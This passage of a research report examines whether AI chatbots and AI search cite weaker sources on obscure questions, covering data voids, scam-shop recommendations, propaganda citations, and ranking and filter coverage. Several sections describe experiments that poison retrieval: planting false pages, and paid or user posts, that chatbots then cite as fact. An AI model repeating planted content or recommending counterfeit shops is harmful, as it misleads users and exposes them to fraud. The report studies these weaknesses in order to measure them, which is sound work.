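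It is also unclear how much coverage a claim needs before the answers improve. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its own articles on them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. One good article is evidently not enough to prevent wrong answers, though heavy coverage may have helped prevent them on the broad questions about Ukraine. However, Full Fact was checking whether the answers were right, and a wrong answer does not always come from a weak source.

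### Small brands and fake shops

Shopping questions make it possible to compare famous and little-known subjects without political controversy. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including where to buy a brand's products, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. Podqi then searched the 6,795 answers for risky sites, counting shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could take over.

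*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about 9% of the chatbots' answers contained at least one risky site, with rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. When a risky site appeared, the chatbot recommended it as a place to shop 57% of the time, mentioned it without comment 34% of the time and warned the user away only 9% of the time.

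Podqi found that risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. This is the clearest case so far of weaker sources on obscure subjects, and Podqi asked far more questions than the Guardian or Alyukov and colleagues did. But the press accounts do not explain how Podqi divided the brands or give the rate for each group. Podqi also sells protection against the problem it measured, so it has an obvious interest in alarming small brands.

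The effect may have several causes. Department stores and large retailers sell famous brands, so a model can name several safe shops, while a small brand may have only its own site. Large companies can also afford to have fake shops taken down. But counterfeiters have more to gain from imitating a famous brand, which should have the opposite effect.

The type of question mattered too. Questions about regional sites and international shipping led to risky sites in 16% of answers. That figure isn't clear evidence about obscurity, even though few people ask whether a brand has a separate shop for Portugal, because some of the questions assumed something false. Antipov reports that the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Accepting a false assumption is a different mistake from picking the worse of two real pages, and the 16% combines both. Mistakes also occurred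 with well-known brands. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the streetwear label Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. That drop is nearly as large as the reported difference between small and famous brands. It would not bias the comparison if Podqi asked about both groups in each round, but it makes any single figure an unreliable measure of how the chatbots behave now.

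Podqi's numbers are also higher because it defines risk broadly. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, from another security company, Netcraft, counts only links to sites that attackers control. Netcraft found them in 1.7% of 2,905 AI answers, mostly to questions such as how to log in to an account with a given brand. Perplexity also did worst in that test. The two companies asked different questions, so both figures could be right, but the gap between 1.7% and Podqi's 9% suggests that many of the sites on Podqi's list were abandoned addresses or dubious sellers rather than active attacks.

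### Niche brands and Google's results

The main evidence that complicates the claim also comes from brand questions. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 216 questions to four AI systems. Half compared two famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and half compared two niche ones, such as the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex. The study then measured how much the sites each system cited overlapped with those in Google's top ten results.

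Their measure, Jaccard overlap, is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose Google returns ten different sites and a model cites five. If they share one site, the overlap is 1/14, or about 7%, and if they share two, it is 2/13, or about 15%.

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, the overlap was three to four percentage points higher on the niche questions. For lists as long as those in the example, that is roughly one extra shared site in every two answers. GPT-4o's overlap rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%, which could be due to chance.

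If obscure questions pushed models towards pages that search engines rank poorly, the overlap should have fallen. Chen and colleagues suggest that niche questions have a narrower scope, so every system ends up at the same few review sites and discussion threads. In support of this, they found that the share of unique sites among those cited fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for niche brands, and that the AI systems agreed with each other slightly more. They do not think that the models were moving closer to Google's way of ranking pages.

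Overlap with Google doesn't measure source quality. If Google's own results are weaker on a niche subject, a model that follows them more closely will cite weaker sources. For a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, the researchers sorted sources into company sites, independent media and community platforms. Sorting the sources for the 216 brand comparisons the same way would have shown whether niche questions led to more company pages or forum posts, but not whether those pages were accurate.

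"Niche" is also relative here. Coffee enthusiasts have reviewed the Aeropress and the Chemex at length, so a question about them is far less obscure than one about a village bridge. Many of the niche questions named a purpose, as in "better for coffee", while questions about the famous pairs usually asked only which brand is better. A more precise question could increase the overlap by itself. The result gives reason to doubt that every less popular subject leads to stranger sources, but it covers only mildly obscure subjects.

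It also does not contradict Podqi's finding. Google's results for a small brand may contain fake shops too, so a model could overlap more with Google and still recommend more scams. Podqi's published rates cover only the chatbots, so they do not show whether shoppers would have done better with an ordinary search.

### Local elections and other languages

Elections should make a good test because a single ballot can include a Senate candidate with wide news coverage and a county official with almost none. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about the US midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

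These sites exploit the decline of local news, so thin coverage may explain the high rate. But the 48.2% pools all the answers, so it doesn't show whether chatbots did worse on little-known candidates. If most of the questions concerned prominent races, the audit would be evidence against the claim that obscure questions get weaker sources, because chatbots would have often cited weak sources on subjects that journalists cover heavily. Asking the same questions about a Senate race and a county race in the same state, and grading every cited site, would show which explanation is right. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it too has a commercial interest in the result.

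Reliable pages may cover a question well in one language and hardly at all in another, so the same question can be more obscure in some languages than in others. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, even in Switzerland, because English is the Pravda network's main language. Their results therefore cannot show whether a German or Armenian speaker would have seen more propaganda. But location can matter even when the language stays the same. When the researchers counted all media under the Russian state's control, not just Pravda, the chatbots were significantly less likely to cite them in Manchester than in Bern.

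A test of language would therefore have to keep the location fixed. It would also have to record which language the model searches in, because Jiang and colleagues saw English-only searches for many questions asked in Chinese. Searching only in English may not harm the answer to a question about American tax law, so a study that mixed such questions with local Chinese ones could understate the effect of language.

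Testers also have to choose between speed and realism. Alyukov and colleagues typed their questions into the chatbots' ordinary websites, which is slow but shows what the public sees. Larger studies often send questions through a company's API, which lets other software use a model. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes research in which the citations from OpenAI's API only partly matched ChatGPT's, and matched more often on the site than on the exact page. An API study could still compare obscure and well-known questions fairly if it used the same API for both, but its rates might differ from what ChatGPT users experience.

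## What happens when few reliable pages exist on a question?

When few reliable pages exist on a question, weak pages make up more of the search results, a problem search engines had before language models did. A model that uses search will then cite more weak pages even if it selects sources the same way it does for other questions. Scarcity alone could therefore explain why models cited more propaganda and fake shops on little-known subjects.

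### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches where relevant pages are few, missing or deeply flawed. He and danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society, point out in *Data Voids* (2018) that people write far more about basketball than about underwater basket weaving, so a search engine has many more pages to choose from for basketball.

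Their example of an ordinary void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but most of the first page came from services such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages, which generate a page for every town in the country. The rest were a few links to Wikipedia, news stories and court records. The generated pages may well be accurate, but probably nobody who knows the place has checked them, so they are weak sources even though nobody meant to mislead.

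Bing also recorded only a handful of searches for Harrold-Oklaunion in February 2018, and Golebiewski and boyd suspected that those were their own. Search engines learn from earlier searches which results people found useful, so for obscure queries they lack both this data and good pages.

The 2019 version of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* describes five types:

- Breaking-news voids open when an event makes many people search for a name or place before reputable outlets have written about it.
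- Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent, surround with their own pages and then push into the news so that people look them up.
- Outdated terms are words that writers have abandoned but some people still search for, which leaves the old name open to anyone who publishes something new under it.
- Fragmented concepts arise when manipulators split one subject into separate vocabularies, so that people who search with different words find different sets of pages.
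- Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded searches that keep returning bad results because nobody has published good pages to outrank them.

These types mostly describe how voids mislead large numbers of people. Neither Harrold-Oklaunion nor the date of a minor abbot's death fits any of them. Golebiewski and boyd consider most voids potentially harmless until something sends many people searching for the same term. That makes sense for a search company deciding where to act first, but a person with an obscure question can get a bad answer even if no one else is asking it.

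It is hard to tell how common voids are. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries through Google in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. They trained a classifier on the warnings that Google then showed above some poor results, and it marked between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality voids. But the queries all came from social media posts, where people often share a search because they want others to run it, so the sample is weak evidence about obscure questions in general. The method also detects voids by sites' bad reputations, so it would probably miss a page of results like Harrold-Oklaunion's, where the sites are dull but not disreputable.

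### How scarcity alone can produce the pattern

Some arithmetic shows how much a scarcity of reliable pages could explain. Suppose a model cites 20% of the reliable candidate pages and 10% of the weak ones.

On a well-covered question, 100 candidate pages might include 90 reliable ones and 10 weak ones. The model cites 18 of the reliable pages and one of the weak ones, so about 5% of its citations are weak. On an obscure question, the 100 pages might include 30 reliable ones and 70 weak ones. The model cites six of the reliable pages and seven of the weak ones, so about 54% of its citations are weak.

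The figure of 20% doesn't affect the result. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, which is easiest to see with odds. If a share *w* of the candidate pages is weak, the odds that a candidate is weak are *w* / (1 − *w*). If the model is *r* times as likely to cite a weak page as a reliable one, the odds that a citation is weak are:

*r* × *w* / (1 − *w*)

With 10% weak pages the odds are 1 to 9 among the candidates. Halving them gives 1 to 18 among the citations, or one citation in 19. With 70% weak pages the odds are 7 to 3, and halving them gives 3.5 to 3, or 54%. The same formula gives results for pickier models:

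| Weak pages among the candidates | Weak citations if *r* is 1/2 | Weak citations if *r* is 1/4 | Weak citations if *r* is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 70% | 54% | 37% | 19% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% | 47% |

So the share of weak citations can rise tenfold even if the model favors reliable pages just as strongly. The model could even favor them more strongly on obscure questions and still cite a larger share of weak pages. If *r* fell from a half to a quarter on the obscure question, 37% of the model's citations would be weak, about seven times the rate on the well-covered one. To keep the rate at 5%, the model would have to be 42 times as likely to cite a reliable page as a weak one.

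Small differences in the supply of weak pages can explain smaller gaps in how often they are cited. When weak pages are rare, doubling their share of the candidate pages roughly doubles their share of the citations. Podqi found that risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. This would follow if fake shops and abandoned addresses made up twice as large a share of the search results for small brands.

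The formula depends on the share of pages that are weak, not on the number of pages. A question about a famous dispute with thousands of good pages and even more bad ones would do worse than a question about an abbot with three pages, all by historians. The same pattern may appear across languages. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. There are many web pages in Russian and Chinese, but state-controlled media produce much of the news in those languages, so a search may return plenty of pages and few reliable ones.

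Google's AI Overviews give a rough idea of how selective a real system is. As described earlier, social media made up about half of the other first-page links but only 14.2% of the Overviews' citations, so its odds fell from about 1 to 1 to about 1 to 6. The Overviews seem far less selective among news sites. On the sites covered by both of two credibility scales, Xu and colleagues found that the Overviews' sources scored 0.005 higher than the other links on one scale and 0.007 lower on the other, which is practically no difference. These comparisons only hint at the true value of *r*, because the first page of results is not the same as the set of candidate pages. They do suggest that a system can avoid one kind of weak source while barely changing the mix of other pages.

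The calculation assumes that *r* is the same for every question, but a model might select pages less strictly when it runs out of good ones and still has an answer to support. It also assumes that the model always cites something. If every candidate page is weak, even a careful model can avoid weak citations only by citing nothing and saying that the evidence is missing. Most importantly, the calculation shows only that scarcity could produce the whole pattern. Showing that it does would require counting the weak pages among the candidates for both kinds of question, and the published comparisons of famous and obscure subjects report only what the models cited or recommended.

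### When one weak page fills the gap

Sadeghi describes a case where false reports had almost no competition. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Several chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Before the story spread, searching for the name turned up little except an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

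Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, and chose these examples to illustrate the danger. Chatbots may also have improved since. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

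*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of hand-picked cases by using a controlled experiment. The researchers invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, modelled on the five types of data void, and put one false but harmless page about each topic online. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. One page gave a made-up scientific reason why the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. Eight of the nine answers on that topic cited the page or listed it as a source.

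The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always with a citation. The rate depended heavily on how easily search engines could find the page, at 56% for the most visible pages, 29% for moderately visible ones and zero for the least visible. Without the least visible pages, the overall rate rises to 42.3%. The three systems had similar totals, but visibility affected them differently. Gemini drew on the most visible pages in 78% of answers and on moderately visible ones in 14%, compared with 38% and 43% for ChatGPT. When reliable pages are scarce, the same planted page may therefore appear often in one system's answers and rarely in another's.

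The user's tone made little difference. The planted content appeared in 34% of answers when the user sounded excited, 31% when neutral and 28% when sceptical, and these differences could be due to chance. Guerra and colleagues can rule out an effect large enough to double or halve the odds, but not a smaller one.

The type of void mattered more. Planted pages turned up most often for questions tied to a recent event and least often for questions that assumed a conspiracy. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded wording may make the models more cautious, but their experiment cannot confirm this. If so, that would add to the doubts about the Guardian's comparison, which used loaded prompts only for the famous subjects.

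ChatGPT mostly answered well when there was no page to find. Before putting the pages online, the researchers asked it about 23 of the topics. It said that 17 did not exist and related the other six to something real, though three of those six answers also contained unsourced claims. This check was small and covered only one system, but it suggests that one weak page on a topic is more dangerous than none, because a model that finds nothing has a reason to abstain, which it loses once it finds a page on the exact subject.

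The experiment does not show that models handle obscure topics worse than well-covered ones, because it had no proper comparison group. It included one topic with heavy news coverage, an absurd claim about an acrylic-nail business linked to the Epstein case. The planted content appeared in one of the nine answers on that topic (11.1%), which is weak evidence that scarcity is a cause. For at least seven other topics with equally visible pages, planted content appeared no more often. Guerra and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic as constant as possible, because how often planted content appeared varied so much between topics. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine answers, while an equally visible page about the return of infrared phone transfers appeared in none. Because of this variation, the 504 answers also provide less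 information than 504 independent answers would.

The 42.3% figure is also a poor guide to obscure questions about real subjects. Most real subjects have at least a few reliable pages, even if they are hard to find, but an invented topic cannot have any. The planted pages looked like professional articles, and many of the questions contained the invented terms, which made it easy to match the pages to the questions. Someone asking about a village bridge would use ordinary words and might get a parish website along with the bad pages.

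After the first misleading page, adding more may do little further damage. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that carry out long research tasks on their own. Without any misleading documents, none of the six set-ups reached the false conclusion being tested for. With one misleading document, they reached it 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 59.5% with two and 58.3% with five. The odds formula predicts that a model will cite more weak pages as their share grows, but the model's conclusion may depend much more on whether there is even one misleading page.

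Sadeghi argues that false claims spread through chatbots because propagandists have saturated the web with them. Saturation may help a system find a false page, but once the system is reading that page, extra copies seem to make little difference.

### Does publishing a reliable page repair the answers?

If a lack of reliable pages causes the problem, adding some should help. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not enough, because new bad pages can replace them as long as nothing better exists. They want search companies and publishers to find risky voids and fill them with good material.

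Full Fact could test whether this works for AI models because it regularly publishes the first careful article on a rumour. Starting in February 2026, reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models the same neutral question about each claim before and after Full Fact published its article. Many people had seen these claims online, so they were not obscure in the usual sense, but often no reliable page had yet addressed them.

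Full Fact lists 39 major errors from the first five months, some of them made by several models at once. Of these, 33 came before it published its article on the claim and six came after, including one new error. On its face, that is a large improvement. Three models had identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three gave correct answers after publication. Grok had been wrong about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model about a claim concerning the commentator Katie Hopkins. Both later gave correct answers that referred to Full Fact's articles.

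Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If a model gets a question right half the time at random, half the questions it gets wrong the first time will come out right on the second attempt without any new article. Full Fact found a handful of cases of this kind of inconsistency for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, when it asked leading models the same 22 questions every day. Other outlets may also have debunked the same rumours in the meantime. The corrections that cite Full Fact are therefore better evidence that its articles helped than the drop from 33 to six. Asking each question twice before publication would show how many errors disappear by themselves.

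After Full Fact had explained that an image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was AI-generated, Grok and one Gemini model got it right, but two other Gemini models still called it real. All of them could in principle have found the article. The published results do not show whether the two models failed to search, searched without finding it, or found it and ignored it. Grok also made a new error that had nothing to do with a scarcity of reliable pages. It correctly dropped a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York, which thousands of reliable pages confirm.

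OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that cannot open a post has to guess what the picture shows, so a lack of good pages would only partly explain its errors. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its current website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it about the results, when articles debunking many of the claims were already online, so the check is weak evidence of how Gemini answers before anyone has published a correction. Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of claims it tested, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its count of errors.

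A reliable page helps only if the model finds it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) examined answers about claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Two OpenAI models that could search the web linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in only 44% to 59% of answers. They may have read the article in other cases without linking to it, and newer models may do better.

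The same researchers then gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles directly. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and less by how they reason about it. The summaries presumably made the test easier by revealing much of the verdict. Even so, the result suggests that many of the errors came from missing evidence, which a good page can supply if the model receives it.

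When someone benefits from the lack of reliable pages for a search phrase, adding better pages may only move the problem to another phrase. Before he murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, Dylann Roof searched Google for "black on white crime" and found a white supremacist site. News coverage of the murders later brought better pages into the results for that phrase, and white nationalists began promoting a different phrase.

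One good page could settle an obscure abbot's dates for years, because nobody is trying to spread wrong ones. It is hard to get anyone to write that page, though. A fact-checker can justify spending a day on a picture that millions of people have seen, but not on a question that three people will ask this year, and there are far too many such questions to answer in advance.

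## Do search ranking and source filters keep weak pages out?

Search ranking and source filters keep out some weak pages, but both depend on people having noticed a site. Ranking uses links and visits from readers, and filters use ratings from reviewers, who have limited time. Both therefore probably work less well on obscure questions. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the main studies did not compare how many weak pages a search system removes for obscure and well-known questions.

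### Relevance and standing

A search engine indexes which words occur on which pages and how often, and uses this index to judge how relevant each page is to a query. In one classic method, matching a rare word counts for more than matching a common one. The engine combines relevance with signs of a site's standing. Zhang and colleagues mention two kinds, link analysis and broader quality criteria. Google's PageRank, the best-known form of link analysis, counts a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are widely linked. A site's age and visitor numbers can also indicate its standing.

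In a much simplified example, suppose a search engine scores each page out of 10 for relevance and out of 10 for standing, then adds the two. For a question about vaccines and autism, dozens of pages score 9 for relevance. Among them, a national health service's page scores 10 for standing and an anti-vaccine blog scores 2, so the health service ranks higher, with 19 points to 11.

If a user asks what year a minor abbot died, a search engine that adds scores for relevance and standing might give a forum post that names him 9 and 3, for a total of 12. A university catalogue that lists him only under the Latin form of his name might get 5 and 6, for a total of 11, and a careful page by the local history society might get 9 and 1, for a total of 10. The forum post would rank first, although its standing is poor and its author may have guessed the year.

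Standing also becomes a noisier measure when few pages compete. If the health service has a million links and the blog has fifty, the gap reflects the choices of many people. But the forum post may have two links to the history society's one only because a friend's blog linked to it.

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls reading online forums in 2016 where people discussed how to dominate Google by capturing search terms that few others used. Robertson and colleagues suggest that queries with few matching pages may be easier to manipulate. In their data, Google's warnings about low-quality results were more common when Google estimated that fewer pages matched the query and when the sites in the results had less traffic. This fits the idea that results are weaker when fewer pages compete, but Google may use traffic or the number of matches to decide when to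 show the warnings.

### Which pages ChatGPT retrieves and cites

Before planting the false pages described earlier, Guerra and colleagues studied which features of real pages are associated with being retrieved and cited. They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a test of very specific questions that usually require a web search. One task is to identify a football match with a Brazilian referee, a certain pattern of yellow cards and an early substitution for injury. For each question, the test lists pages with the information needed to answer it.

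The researchers compared 894 listed pages that ChatGPT retrieved with 4,153 that it did not, and 229 pages that it cited with 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite. ChatGPT itself marked which of 15 features each page had, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. The table gives odds ratios for some of the features. An odds ratio of 2 means pages with the feature had twice the odds of retrieval or citation, after allowing for the other features.

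| Feature of the page | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics or other figures near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References to outside sources in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary near the top | 1.00* | 1.32 |
| Clear provenance (named author or organisation, contact details, date) | 0.88 | 0.91* |
| Quotation from a named expert | 0.87 | 0.89* |
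| Plain-language explanations | 0.94* | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

*Could be due to chance.

Clear provenance is one of the first things a careful reader looks for, but here ChatGPT was slightly less likely to retrieve pages that had it, and there was no clear difference in how likely it was to cite them. ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages that referred to outside sources, so its choices were related to at least one sign of care.

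These are associations, and the questions may explain some of them. BrowseComp questions are full of dates and counts, so a page with figures near the top is more likely to match one. Technical terms may be common on the specialist sites that cover such subjects. The results also cover only one system and have no comparison group of well-known questions. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the pages AI search cited were somewhat easier to read than those in ordinary search results. They used readability formulas and a different comparison, so both findings may be right, but neither supports a general rule about which writing style AI search is more likely to cite.

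Guerra and colleagues tested this more directly with their 56 planted false pages. They gave 46 of the pages all five of the features that had looked most useful (technical terms, figures, references, a summary and safety advice) and gave the other ten none of them. The features made no detectable difference. The experiment could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect. Perhaps the features help a page only when it has competitors, and the invented topics had none.

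How easily search engines could find a page mattered most. The most visible pages were on a site more than six years old that other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically. The next group were on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand. The least visible pages, which no model used, were on new sites that nobody submitted. Ranking and indexing can therefore keep a weak page out, but the false pages on the established site often got through. Because age, links and indexing varied together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

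### Fit and standing in Chinese AI search

In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), Zhen, Liu and colleagues report that citation is more closely associated with how well a page's content fits the question than with the site's standing. They examined 160,860 citations that Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen gave when answering 614 questions. They scored each site's standing from 0 to 1 based on how many of its pages the search engine Baidu had indexed, a rating from the marketing data company 5118, and the age and type of its official registration.

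The result is weaker than it sounds because "fit" means how closely a page resembles the finished answer, and a page that a model draws on will resemble the answer almost by definition. The study also covers only pages that the platforms cited, so it would miss any page whose low standing kept it out of the search results. Standing could therefore matter a great deal at that earlier stage.

The more useful model leaves out fit and predicts how heavily an answer draws on each cited page. Once a page was cited, its site's standing made almost no difference to how much of it the answer used. Standing ranked tenth of the model's 11 factors, with 4.5% of the total importance, while the length of the cited text ranked first, with 24%. Answers drew heavily on about 16% of the citations with the lowest standing scores and about 14% of those with the highest.

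Standing was also a poor guide to who had checked a page. Government sites averaged 0.37, below the 0.53 average for social media and independent creators. A system that filtered pages by this score would favour a popular video platform over many county offices. Zhen and colleagues say that the score measures performance in search, not an institution's credibility. They work for the research institute of Aidso, which makes a tool for monitoring AI search and so benefits if people believe the old rules of search marketing no longer apply.

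### Anyone can post on many of the most cited sites

Links and visits usually build the standing of a whole site, but on many sites anyone can write a page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues asked ten Chinese and American AI search platforms 120 questions in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most cited sites received 21% to 71% of the citations, depending on the platform. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a platform's ten most cited sites. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and faced only low or medium barriers on 15.

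Ownership seems to affect which sites these systems cite. Baidu's Wenxin drew 24% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other AI platforms. ByteDance's Doubao showed almost the same pattern with ByteDance's sites. This may be partly because a company can easily index its own sites, but the preference is unrelated to whether anyone checked the pages.

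To test whether AI platforms would cite new posts, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles about three topics on sites the platforms already cited often. Within a week, eight of the ten platforms had cited the articles about an invented concept. Only three cited those arguing a position on a subject already discussed at length. This is consistent with existing pages crowding out new ones.

A third topic, a product the researchers invented, complicates that explanation. Only three platforms cited the articles about it, although nobody had written about the product before. This may be because shopping questions involve comparisons, so an invented product still has to compete with real ones. But the topics also differed in subject and type of question, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a single cause.

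The researchers also tested whether the choice of site mattered, using five pairs of matched articles about little-known places. In every pair, the article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any appeared in an answer. On a WordPress site that the researchers ran, 40 posts produced no citation within a week. The pairs also differed in topic and site, so these counts don't establish how many posts on a rarely cited site generally match one on a frequently cited site. The results suggest that AI search may miss a careful local historian's personal website but cite an anonymous post on a large platform.

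A marketing company published 13 posts about an invented research method within 28 minutes of being paid $14, and the chatbot Doubao cited one of them an hour later. This was a single purchase, so it shows that paid posts can get cited but not how often that happens.

### What filters cover

Filters can catch weak pages that ranking misses. A blocklist removes named sites. Site ratings let a search system rank low-scoring sites lower. Stricter rules for health, law and money require better sources where mistakes do the most harm. Warning banners caution the reader without changing the results.

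Source rules for particular subjects can keep weak pages out of answers to some obscure questions. A rule for medical questions, for example, can cover a rare disease as well as flu. Zhen and colleagues found that government sites received about 15% of citations on law, 8% on healthcare and 5% on finance, compared with 1% to 4% on most consumer subjects. Stricter rules may explain the difference, but governments also publish more about law than about hotels. Such rules are unlikely to cover a question about when a village bridge was built. The safety filters that OpenAI described to the Guardian, for instance, target links associated with severe harms, which a wrong construction date would not cause.

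Blocklists and ratings have a different limit, because they cover only sites that someone has assessed. When Zhang and colleagues looked up the sites in their study in several databases, they found Media Bias/Fact Check news ratings for 29% of the sites that ChatGPT cited, 20% of Gemini's and 16% to 17% of those cited by the other four AI systems. The security service VirusTotal had records for all of the sites. But it combines reports from dozens of security companies, which can scan a site for malicious software without judging whether its content is true, so its records don't show whether a page's facts are correct.

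The PC1 quality scores described earlier also have large gaps in coverage. When Robertson and colleagues used them to study Google, only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million results pages from the first round of searches contained a rated site that was not social media. On the other pages, more than a third of the total, the scores gave no information about any ordinary website.

Reviewers have good reason to start with popular sites, since rating a major newspaper helps millions of readers and an hour spent on a rarely cited site helps far fewer. But that leaves many sites unrated. In the "Synthetic Sources?" audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that AI search cited 59% of the 7,675 sites in their data only once and another 16.5% only twice. Reviewers would have to assess about 4,500 sites to cover those cited once, and a new set of questions would bring up thousands more. Some of the 4,500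 may be famous sites that happened to appear once in answers to 712 questions, so the figure may overstate how many were obscure.

Fact-checkers also focus on claims that get attention, and readers may see a distorted version of what they publish. Fact-checkers use a data format called ClaimReview to make the claim and their verdict readable by software. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports that Google has removed support for the format. In a small survey of its recent fact-checks, Full Fact found that 10% to 15% of Google searches displayed them in a way that suggested the opposite conclusion.

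### How uneven coverage creates a gap

Suppose a filter removes 95% of the weak sites that have ratings, and nothing else. Ratings cover 80% of the weak sites that appear for well-known disputes and 20% of those that appear for obscure questions. The share of weak sites that the filter removes is its success rate multiplied by the coverage:

- For well-known disputes, 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, so 24% get through.
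- For obscure questions, 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%, so 81% get through.

The filter is 95% accurate on rated sites for both groups, but it lets through more than three times as large a share of the weak sites on obscure questions. A company that tested it only on rated sites would see no problem.

Making the filter more accurate would barely help. If it caught every rated weak site, it would remove 20% of the weak sites on obscure questions instead of 19%. If 40% of those weak sites were rated instead of 20%, the filter would remove 38% of them at its current accuracy.

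The gap grows when reliable pages are also scarce. In the earlier example, weak pages made up 10 of 100 candidates for a well-covered question and 70 of 100 for an obscure one. If each page comes from a different site, the filter leaves 2.4 weak pages beside 90 reliable ones in the first case and 56.7 beside 30 in the second:

| | Weak candidates before | Weak candidates after | Weak citations before | Weak citations after |
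|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered question | 10% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Obscure question | 70% | 65% | 54% | 49% |

As before, the last two columns assume that the model is half as likely to cite a weak page as a reliable one. The filter improves the answers to both questions, but it removes most of the weak citations on the question that had fewer to begin with.

The coverage figures of 80% and 20% are invented. Measuring the real ones would require a sample of weak sites from each kind of question, graded by people who did not rely on existing ratings. If existing ratings covered weak sites equally well for both kinds of question, the filter would remove the same share of weak sites from each.

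### Google's warning banners

Google has tried a filter that does not depend on outside ratings. It developed three banners, for results that match the query poorly, results that are changing quickly and results of doubtful quality. In the last kind, Google told users that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic". Robertson and colleagues ran searches in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and recorded which queries produced a banner each time.

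About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The low-quality banner appeared on 301 results pages in the first round, or about one in 5,000. By the second round, it had disappeared for 154 of those queries and appeared for 74 others. In the third round, it did not appear at all.

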